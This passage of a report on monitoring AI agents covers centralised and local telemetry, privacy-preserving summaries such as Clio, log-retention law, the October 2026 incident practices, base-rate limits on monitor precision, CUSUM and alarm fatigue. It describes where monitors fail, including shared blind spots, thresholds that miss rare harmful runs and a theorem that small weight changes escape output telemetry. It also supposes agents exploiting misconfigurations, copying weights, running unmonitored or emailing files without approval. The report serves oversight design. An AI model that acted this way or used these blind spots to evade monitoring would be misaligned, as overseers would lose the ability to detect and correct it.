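A developer can also measure the overlap by planting harmful events and counting how many get past every sensor. Five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.6, would all miss about 1 event in 100 (0.4⁵). With the shared blind spot, they would all miss about 20 in 100. However, the test would reveal the blind spot only if the testers thought to plant events there.

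### What a centre costs

Reading everything is expensive. If a company's agents complete a million runs a day with 50,000 tokens in each, and a monitor costs $1 per million tokens, reading every run once would cost $50,000 a day. A cheap filter that passed on 2% of the runs would reduce the monitor's cost to $1,000 a day, but the monitor would never read anything the filter missed. Storing logs also costs money. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* describes how US federal agencies have to decide how much log data they can afford to keep searchable, and recommends a shared monitoring service that CISA runs at no charge to them.

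Central processing also adds delay, because entries have to reach the centre and a rule that needs two sensors cannot produce an alert until the second one fires. If the payroll search required ten refusals, it would not raise an alert until the end of the second day. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react. When an action is obviously harmful on its own, blocking it immediately with a local program is better than detecting it centrally an hour later.

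If the central monitor fails, the developer loses sight of every agent at once. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance calls for policies on shutting agents down when monitors stop working or someone tampers with them. Such a policy prevents agents from running unwatched, but it also lets a fault in one monitoring service halt all of a company's agents. A central monitor is also an attractive target because it reads text that the agents write. National Law Review reports that the guidance includes a related precaution of treating any output that a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor.

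The central store may contain medical questions, trade secrets and passwords from thousands of users, so a single leak could expose them all. Removing names is not enough to hide users' identities. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from work on agent identifiers that an outsider could identify an agent's user from timestamps and details of the agent's activities.

A central team applies one set of criteria to everything. If the team decides that a certain kind of behaviour is harmless, alerts about it disappear across the company, and nobody else may be in a position to disagree. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of its agents, would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates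 AI systems, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

### Processing records where they are

A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by leaving records where they are and moving less information. The table compares four approaches on the payroll example and on a single run in which an agent uses a stolen password.

| Approach | What reaches the centre | 40 refusals over eight days | One stolen password |
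|---|---|---|---|
| Central processing | Full records | Visible | Visible |
| Local scoring | Alerts | Invisible, as no run causes an alert | Visible if the local monitor recognises it |
| Federated analysis | Answers to set questions | Visible if the centre asks about that account | Visible only if a question happens to cover it |
| Private summaries | Descriptions or totals for large groups | Probably visible | Deliberately hidden |

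In local scoring, a monitor on each machine reads that machine's records and sends the centre only what looks suspicious. This is fast and keeps most private data on the machine. To catch some of the activity that local scoring misses, each machine can also send a few facts about harmless-looking runs. For example, if every machine used the same secret formula to turn access keys into codes, the centre could count how many runs used a given key without learning the key.

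The records can also stay in several places as long as investigators can reach them. FedScoop reports that a May 2026 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-26-14, allows federal agencies to store logs this way if their security teams can access the necessary information. This avoids copying the records, but a search then depends on every store being available and using compatible formats.

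In federated analysis, the centre sends the same question to each site, and each site returns only an answer. Secure aggregation can even hide the separate answers. Suppose that three companies have had 3, 5 and 4 refused logins from one address. Each pair of companies agrees on a random number, which one adds to its answer and the other subtracts:

- A and B agree on 17, A and C on 30, and B and C on 8.
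- A sends 3 + 17 + 30 = 50.
- B sends 5 − 17 + 8 = −4.
- C sends 4 − 30 − 8 = −34.

The three numbers add up to 12, the true total, but none of them reveals a company's own count. The method works only if everyone counts the same thing. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who complained that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which prevents them from building common monitoring tools. The centre also has to know what to ask, and an investigator who wants to follow up on the total of 12 has to go back to the companies for evidence.

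Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that one person's data makes little difference to it. For any two sets of data that differ in one record, the probability of any result from one set is at most *e*^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, a common method typically adds noise of two or three to a count. If the protected record is one run, a count of 40 refusals would still stand out, but a count of one could not be reliably told apart from zero. Differential privacy therefore makes rare events hard to find, because it protects a single harmful run as much as an innocent one.

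### Clio and later summary systems

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early and well-known system of private summaries. It was designed to show Anthropic how people used its Claude models without requiring analysts to read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language, leaving out details that identify anyone.
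2. A program converts these notes into lists of numbers and groups the conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

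Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Anthropic reported that Clio also found a network of automated accounts that had used similar prompts to write spam for manipulating search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network.

This success involved many accounts doing the same thing. An agent that misbehaves once would fall into a group too small to keep, or disappear into a large group with an innocent description. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and Rao and colleagues repeat their warning that Clio's findings may not carry over to AI systems with different abilities and users. Clio's summaries also record topics better than actions, so a coding run that deletes one log file could easily get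 the same summary as one that doesn't.

In 2025, Anthropic described a method for monitoring agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice harm that is visible only across many interactions, such as the mass production of fake clicks. The same year, Google researchers introduced Urania, which produces similar insights to Clio's but formally guarantees differential privacy, whereas Clio relied on instructions to a model and minimum group sizes. OpenAI has also published an aggregated study of how people use ChatGPT. Rao and colleagues contrast such public summaries with tools that keep everything inside the developer or the deployer and rely on other privacy safeguards. The internal tools are more useful for finding hidden activity, because a reviewer can trace a suspicious pattern back to the run.

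### Who holds the records

All of these methods assume that someone can obtain or query the records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes how these records are usually divided when a customer uses an agent that a vendor hosts. The vendor has the record of the run, which better shows what the agent was trying to do. The customer has the logs of its own login system, cloud services and data stores, which better show what the agent did. Neither party can combine these records without the other.

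Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views on such problems for NIST, which held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The agency also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. The resulting catalogue of difficulties is useful, but it does not measure how common or serious each one is, and the workshops took place about a year before the incidents of summer 2026.

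Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information that monitoring requires. Participants said they could not tell what outside applications did with their data. The NIST report also cites an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. The teams were examining a model rather than doing live monitoring, but the exercise is one of the few direct comparisons of investigators with and without such data.

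The NIST report presents privacy mainly as an unsolved problem. Participants asked how they could review system logs without intruding on users, and how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection. A remote centre cannot monitor such a system, so the monitoring has to happen on site.

Rao and colleagues found that participants did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. According to the literature they reviewed, no central body receives reports of serious flaws, and each incident database uses its own criteria. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Someone who wanted to learn whether other developers' agents had tried the same trick would therefore have had no obvious place to look.

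NIST's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants, reached similar conclusions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted contracts to specify when vendors must notify customers of incidents and who is responsible for what. They also observed that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. The original records are therefore more valuable than they are for ordinary software, where repeating the same steps often reproduces the fault. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how its log management guidance should change to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence.

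### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If only the deployer holds the logs, Article 19 does not require the provider to obtain a copy.

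Article 72 comes closer to requiring central processing. It requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and inform the provider of certain risks and serious incidents.

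Under amendments made in 2026, the Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Post-market monitoring covers the same systems, so in practice it follows the same dates. Many of the agents in recent incidents would probably fall outside these rules, since a general coding or research agent is not automatically high-risk. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, but this duty sets no minimum period for keeping logs.

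US federal agencies have a more specific rule for their own systems. According to FedScoop, memorandum M-26-14 requires them to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. The longer period lets analysts re-examine old activity when they learn of a new warning sign. The memorandum covers security logs in general and doesn't require agencies to record an AI agent's prompts or reasoning.

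### The joint practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers.

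The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. If an outsider manipulates the agent through hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and don't count them as control incidents. This distinction is sensible for assigning causes, but a monitor often cannot make it at the time. An agent that emails a confidential file produces the same network entry whether it acted on its own initiative or followed a hidden instruction on a web page. An organization would have to detect both kinds of event and separate them during the investigation.

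Several of the preparatory practices would make central monitoring easier. Operators should identify ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also restrict agents to their intended communication channels and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. Like the mail gateway in Zhao's example, this gateway provides an independent record as long as agents cannot bypass it. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a gateway should not be the only sensor.

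National Law Review summarises detection practices for operators. They should define each agent's permitted scope, which would supply the written boundary Arora found missing in many organizations. They should monitor the model, the agent's reasoning, the harness, the host machine and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and their logs. They should place decoys to catch agents that go outside their permitted scope, and test the monitors by attacking them.

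The TechRadar piece objects that this list omits identity records, such as logs of which credentials and permissions an agent used. Its author works for a security vendor and has an interest in companies collecting more of these logs, but the objection is a good one. In Zhao's example, only the authorization server's log could show that the agent had sent an email without approval. The practices do include limiting agents' access and revoking credentials that an agent has obtained, but an operator can hardly revoke those credentials reliably without a record of them.

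The agencies recommend time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct an agent's run, tool calls and reasoning. National Law Review adds that companies should reconcile this logging with their privacy duties before an incident. Operators should also preserve rejected actions and tool calls, which SWE-agent did not save in the runs that Dai and colleagues examined. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that monitoring and logging work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the original run.

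## False alarms and the mathematics of rare events

Replaying an old incident tests only whether a monitor would catch it. A monitor that flagged every run would pass that test, but it would be useless because people would still have to review every run. How useful an alert is depends on the monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that point to harmful runs, and precision depends heavily on how rare those runs are.

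### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. The chance that a random run is harmful and the monitor flags it is *bR*. The chance that it is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway is (1 − *b*)*F*. Precision is the harmful part of this total:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, *b* was 0.02, *R* was 0.6 and *F* was 0.05, which gives 0.012 / 0.061, or about 20%.

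Now suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 10,009 alerts are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. Even perfect recall would add only one real alert. For half the alerts to be real at the same recall, the number of false alerts would have to fall from 10,000 to 9. This requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in 10 million, roughly 1,100 times lower.

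An alert from this monitor is still strong evidence. It is 900 times as likely for a harmful run as for a harmless one (0.9 / 0.001), and it raises the chance that a run is harmful from one in a million to about one in 1,100. The chance remains low after an alert because it started so low. The absence of an alert lowers the chance tenfold, to about one in 10 million, but that figure is low mainly because harmful runs were already so rare.

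The next table keeps the monitor the same and changes only the base rate.

| Harmful runs | Alerts per 10 million runs | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,900 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,990 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,899 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% |

The last two rows have nearly the same number of alerts, although one has ten times as many harmful runs. A developer therefore cannot estimate the base rate by counting alerts, and has to investigate them.

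### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

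Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70% at the same false-positive rate, the proportion falls only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's effectiveness more than missed intrusions do. He doubted that any detector could achieve such a low false-positive rate while catching 50% to 70% of intrusions.

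Axelsson acknowledged that his figures were assumptions and called for measurements to replace them. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. He later published a journal version of the paper. Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recommending that researchers analyse false positives as carefully as they do successful detections.

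The calculation also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose a monitor checks each of an agent's actions with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and flags the whole run if it flags any action. If its errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 actions has about a 5% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Developers comparing two monitors therefore need to check whether each false-positive rate is per action or per run.

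### Test sets with too many attacks

Published results for agent monitors often come from tests in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for attacks or abnormal behaviour in agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

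They then trained several detectors of their own and calculated how these would perform if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack. One caught 77% of the attacks and flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. It would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with about twelve false alerts for every real one. If only 0.1% of sessions contained an attack, 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

The type of harmless session affected precision about as much as the base rate did. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% when they all came from a set of deliberately difficult cases. A developer whose agents do a lot of legitimate security work, for example, would probably get more false alerts than these tests suggest for ordinary office work.

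*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes the same effect for a detector of failed runs. In the test data, 87% of the runs had failed, and the detector's precision was between 97% and 99%. At a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, precision would fall to 25% if one run in twenty failed and to 6% if one in a hundred did. Benchmarks can avoid misleading readers by reporting precision at a realistic base rate, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does for monitors that read agents' runs.

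### Moving the threshold

Most monitors give each run a score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the monitor miss more harmful runs.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each threshold is one point on the curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero, to the top right, where it flags everything and both rates are one. Axelsson illustrates the top right with a rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

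The table gives points on one such curve for the 10 million runs. The calculation assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, spaced so that the curve passes through the original monitor's recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 9.8 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
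| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 7.4 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 54% | 5.4 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 35% | 3.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 20% | 2.0 | 1 | 67% |

Precision rises down the table because the monitor discards false alerts faster than real ones, but its ability to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones stays the same. When half the alerts are real, the monitor catches only about 26% of the harmful runs. The developer needs a better monitor, with a curve above and to the left of this one's, to catch 90% of the harmful runs while keeping half the alerts real. In this example, the centres of the two bell curves would have to be about 6.1 standard deviations apart instead of 4.4.

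*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that flag people who match a certain number of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false positives very quickly, but the system also misses more real targets, which offsets some of the gain. Near-perfect precision has little practical use, because a system that strict flags almost nobody.

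Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.999, although at its original threshold more than 99.9% of its alerts are false. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so even an excellent score is little help in predicting how many alerts will be real. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues that produced twelve false alerts for every real one had an AUROC of 0.879.

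*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. A team with time for about 100 alerts would use the fourth row of the table and miss nearly half of the harmful runs. The threshold may also need regular adjustment. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from their detector, as if the agents had started using entirely new tools, the share of harmless sessions above the same threshold rose from 19% to 66%.

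### Tiers, second monitors and groups

A developer can keep all 10,009 alerts and change how people review them instead of raising the threshold. The table compares several options under assumptions explained below.

| Approach | Items people review | Real alerts included | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 10,009 | 9 | 1,670 |
| Raise the threshold to 1 in 100,000 | 105 | 5.4 | 18 |
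| Review the most severe tier only | 500 | 3 | 83 |
| Add a second monitor | 108 | 8.1 | 18 |
| Group alerts by cause | 400 groups | 9 | 133 |

Severity tiers sort alerts by how much damage the activity could do if it were real. In the table's example, 500 alerts, 3 of them real, concern actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting backups or sending out passwords. Reviewers can deal with those first. The other six real alerts wait in the lower tiers, where reviewers may never read them. Early warning signs, such as a refused request for a file, are likely to end up there too because they do no damage by themselves.

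A second monitor rereads only the runs that the first one flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive. In the table, it is assumed to pass on 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. Because it wrongly dismisses the other 10% of real alerts, overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

The assumption that the second monitor passes on only 1% of the harmless runs it receives may be too optimistic. The first monitor already flagged those runs as suspicious, so they are harder to judge than a random sample. If the second monitor passed on 20% of them, people would have about 2,000 alerts to review, which would take 335 hours.

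A more powerful model doesn't necessarily make a better second-stage monitor. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, with two different models. On one set of artificial sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31% of the harmless sessions and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 22%. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, Claude flagged 4% and Llama flagged 17%. Neither test used AlignmentCheck as a second stage, but the results suggest that developers should test a second monitor on their own flagged runs before relying on it.

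Grouping alerts by cause lets a reviewer decide about many at once. The table assumes 400 groups that take 20 minutes each. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a security company's customer that sold a folding table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. A reviewer could safely dismiss all those alarms together, but turning the rule off would have removed protection against real attacks. A real attack can also end up in a group with a familiar, innocent explanation, and the reviewer may then dismiss it with the rest.

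These methods can be combined with one another and with rules that require several sensors to agree. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems in Abbasi and colleagues' audit, first uses fixed rules or a small trained classifier, then a list of permitted actions, and finally a language model as a judge. Recall losses compound across stages, so a developer who combines stages has to measure the recall of the whole sequence.

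### Slow activity and the running sum

A threshold on single events misses an agent that does something slightly unusual many times. Responding to every weak signal takes too much work, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which wait for more evidence before responding. Another way to gather evidence is to add up weak signals over time.

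The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total *S* that starts at zero. At each step *t*, it adds the new measurement *x*(*t*) and subtracts a fixed allowance *k* for normal activity:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The total can't go below zero, so a long period of good behaviour doesn't delay a later alarm. If *x* is 1 at every step, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4, the total starts at 0 and grows by 0.5 each step. It reaches 4 at the eighth step and triggers the alarm at the ninth, when it reaches 4.5.

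In the earlier payroll example, an agent caused five refused logins a day for eight days. Suppose that one refusal a day is normal and the developer sets *k* to 3 and *h* to 10. The total rises by two a day and reaches 12 on the sixth day, which triggers an alarm. A simple rule of ten refusals in one day would never have triggered an alarm. But if the agent caused only three refusals a day, the total would stay at zero. The developer could lower *k* to catch this, but that would cause more false alarms when ordinary users have an unusually high number of refused logins in a week.

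*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) applies CUSUM to models that keep changing their own weights while in use. Each measurement is the change in the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs since the previous update. Reaching the lower of two limits triggers 24 hours of shadow testing, in which the model runs without affecting real decisions, and reaching the higher one requires a person's approval.

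Nagaraj cites a classical result that, among tests with the same tolerance for false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change. The result holds exactly only if each measurement is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is after the change than before it. Calculating that ratio requires good statistical models of both normal and harmful activity, and developers rarely have a good model of a new kind of misbehaviour. Nagaraj's version uses a simpler measurement that is generally only near-optimal.

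The false-alarm rate of a CUSUM test is usually stated as the average time between false alarms. Nagaraj suggests 250 business days, or about a year, for the lower limit. That rate is manageable for one model, but a company that ran a separate test on each of 10,000 accounts would get about 40 false alarms every business day.

### Alarm fatigue among security analysts

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, and stole customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new $1.6 million detection system flagged the malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have distrusted the alarm, and say that many security teams avoid automatic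 responses because of false positives.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. Axelsson expected that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. In a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff cited by Yang, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), 51% said that the volume of alerts overwhelmed their team, and 55% were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritise and respond to them. These opinions do not show how many real attacks the teams missed.

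Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organization's network. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, not a measurement. Many of these false alarms were what another analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something the organization has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java.

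An agent monitor can have the same problem. If an agent's task is to change a password, a rule that flags password access will fire correctly, but the alert will still waste a reviewer's time. To avoid such alerts, the monitor needs information about the agent's assigned task rather than a more accurate detector of password access.

Alahmadi and colleagues discuss an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not consider false alarms a significant issue. Drawing partly on personal experience, Roden suggests in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019) that false alarms may even help analysts by teaching them what normal activity looks like.

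*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a direct test with 52 volunteers recruited through a university. They judged simulated alarms about impossible travel, such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. One group received 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other 7 real and 43 false. The results below exclude one participant who failed an attention check.

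| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups' detection rates for real alarms did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Most of the drop in precision probably follows from Bayes' rule, because the second group had far fewer real alarms to find. The first group escalated roughly 21% of its false alarms. If the second group had judged alarms in exactly the same way, its precision would still have been only about 40%. Both groups also made the correct decision about three quarters of the time. The extra time is therefore better evidence than the drop in precision that false alarms affected people's behaviour.

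The experiment lasted under an hour, so it could not measure the effects of months of false alarms. It also used a much lower share of false alarms than the 99.9% in the 10-million-run example. The paper cites an experiment on phishing emails in which people were worse at detecting threats only when 99% of the alarms were false.

Experienced analysts make mistakes too. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. According to the study's abstract, 83% of their decisions were correct, but they rarely gave a correct justification. If reviewers were equally accurate on the 10,009 alerts, they would wrongly escalate about 1,700 harmless runs and dismiss one or two of the nine harmful ones. The comparison is rough because the record of an agent's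 run is longer and less familiar than a typical security alarm.

### A theoretical limit on telemetry

In the same August 2026 paper, Nagaraj proves that some changes to a self-updating model will escape any monitoring that measures behaviour with limited precision. An inspector sends the model a fixed, secret set of test inputs and uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare its output probabilities with earlier ones. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match and positive when they differ. Because of noise, the inspector can't detect a divergence of δ or less.

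The proof has four steps:

1. If the weights do not change, the divergence is zero.
2. The output probabilities change continuously with the weights and never reach zero, so the divergence also changes continuously.
3. There is therefore some distance *r* greater than zero such that any change in the weights smaller than *r*, in any direction, produces a divergence below δ.
4. The inspector cannot detect any of those changes.

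The argument assumes that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, that δ is greater than zero, and that the inspector judges the model only by its outputs on the test inputs. These assumptions are mild, so the conclusion is modest, much like saying that a ruler marked in millimetres cannot measure a much smaller difference. Nagaraj does not derive how large the undetectable region is, how quickly it shrinks as δ gets smaller, or how it depends on the amount of telemetry. He also argues that a few telemetry readings cannot determine billions of weights, but he calls this a heuristic and does not rely on it.

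He measures the region's size by ε*(δ), the size of the largest undetectable change, and says it shrinks as δ does. But in his own example model it is infinite, because adding the same amount to every output score, however large the amount, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such changes have no effect on behaviour. This problem does not affect the proof that small changes in every direction go undetected.

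In a simulation with a tiny model of 24 weights, Nagaraj changed the weights in 20 random directions chosen to have little effect on performance. All 20 changes of size 0.01 escaped detection, but none of size 0.05 did. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't show how much could be hidden in a large language model.

A small change in weights isn't necessarily harmful, and the theorem only guarantees that undetected changes barely affect outputs on the test inputs. A more worrying change would leave those outputs alone and alter behaviour on other inputs. Nagaraj warns that a test set can miss drift in areas it doesn't cover, which better precision would not solve. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to an agent with fixed weights that sends one forbidden email, because the proof relies on a continuous quantity and the email either leaves a log entry or doesn't.

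The paper has a more informative result for slow changes. If a model's weights drift steadily at a rate μ amid random noise of size σ, the time needed to detect the drift is proportional to σ²/μ². Halving the drift rate quadruples the detection time, and sampling the weights more often during the same period doesn't help.

Nagaraj therefore recommends combining telemetry with periodic direct inspections of the weights. If hidden changes could accumulate at up to 0.5 units a week and the inspector could tolerate 10 units, she would have to inspect the weights at least every 20 weeks. Nagaraj does not derive the rate of hidden change, so the inspector has to estimate or assume it.

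## What sensor networks in other fields have shown

Many of the error rates in the previous section are assumptions or come from short tests. Some older sensor networks operated for decades, and historians, military reviewers and scientists have since checked parts of their records against other evidence. One was built to detect submarines, another supply trucks, and a third nuclear explosions.

### SOSUS and the sounds of submarines

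The US Navy built the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) in the 1950s to warn of Soviet submarines approaching the United States. It laid hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the sea floor in lines about 1,000 feet long. The Navy placed them in a deep layer of water because that layer traps low-frequency sound and can carry it for thousands of miles. Howard (2011), a naval officer, describes in *Fixed Sonar Systems* how the network grew from one test array in the Bahamas in 1951 to 36 stations in 1981.

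Cables carried the sound to stations on shore, where machines printed charts of its frequencies over time. A pump or generator that turns at a steady speed hums at a steady frequency, which appears on such a chart as a line. If the hum has power *S* and the background noise has power *N* in each hertz of frequency, the ratio of signal to noise in a band *B* hertz wide is

*S* / (*N* × *B*)

Listening to a 0.1-hertz band instead of a 100-hertz band makes the hum stand out 1,000 times more, as long as the hum stays within the narrower band.

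Each station needed a hundred or more people to run it day and night, according to Merrill, a retired engineer from a Navy undersea warfare laboratory. The stations reported to regional evaluation centres, which compared detections from different arrays and added other intelligence, such as bearings on radio transmissions. The centres then gave ships and aircraft an area to search. This area could be very large, because a one-degree error in a bearing amounts to about 17 miles at a range of 1,000 miles. Even if the original position was exact, a submarine moving at 8 knots could be anywhere within an area of about 3,200 square nautical miles by the time an aircraft arrived four hours later.

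Howard describes the false-alarm rate as relatively high. Crews often spent a long time pursuing merchant ships and marine life. Fin whales were a particular problem because they make very low, regular pulses at about 20 hertz. Watkins and his co-authors recall that the pulses often seemed too mechanical to come from an animal, and that researchers had good evidence linking them to fin whales only by 1962. Rothenberg reports in *The Cold War's Accidental Whale Observatory* that some listeners suspected a secret Soviet system for detecting American submarines. The Navy later used recordings and separate guides for each ocean to train its operators to recognise whale calls. But in summer, so many fin whales called at once that they could make submarines harder to find.

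The Navy could test the network on its own submarines. In 1961, SOSUS stations tracked the missile submarine USS George Washington across the Atlantic. This showed that the network could follow a submarine over a long distance, but it did not show that analysts would recognise a Soviet one.

### Eight years with the wrong reference sounds

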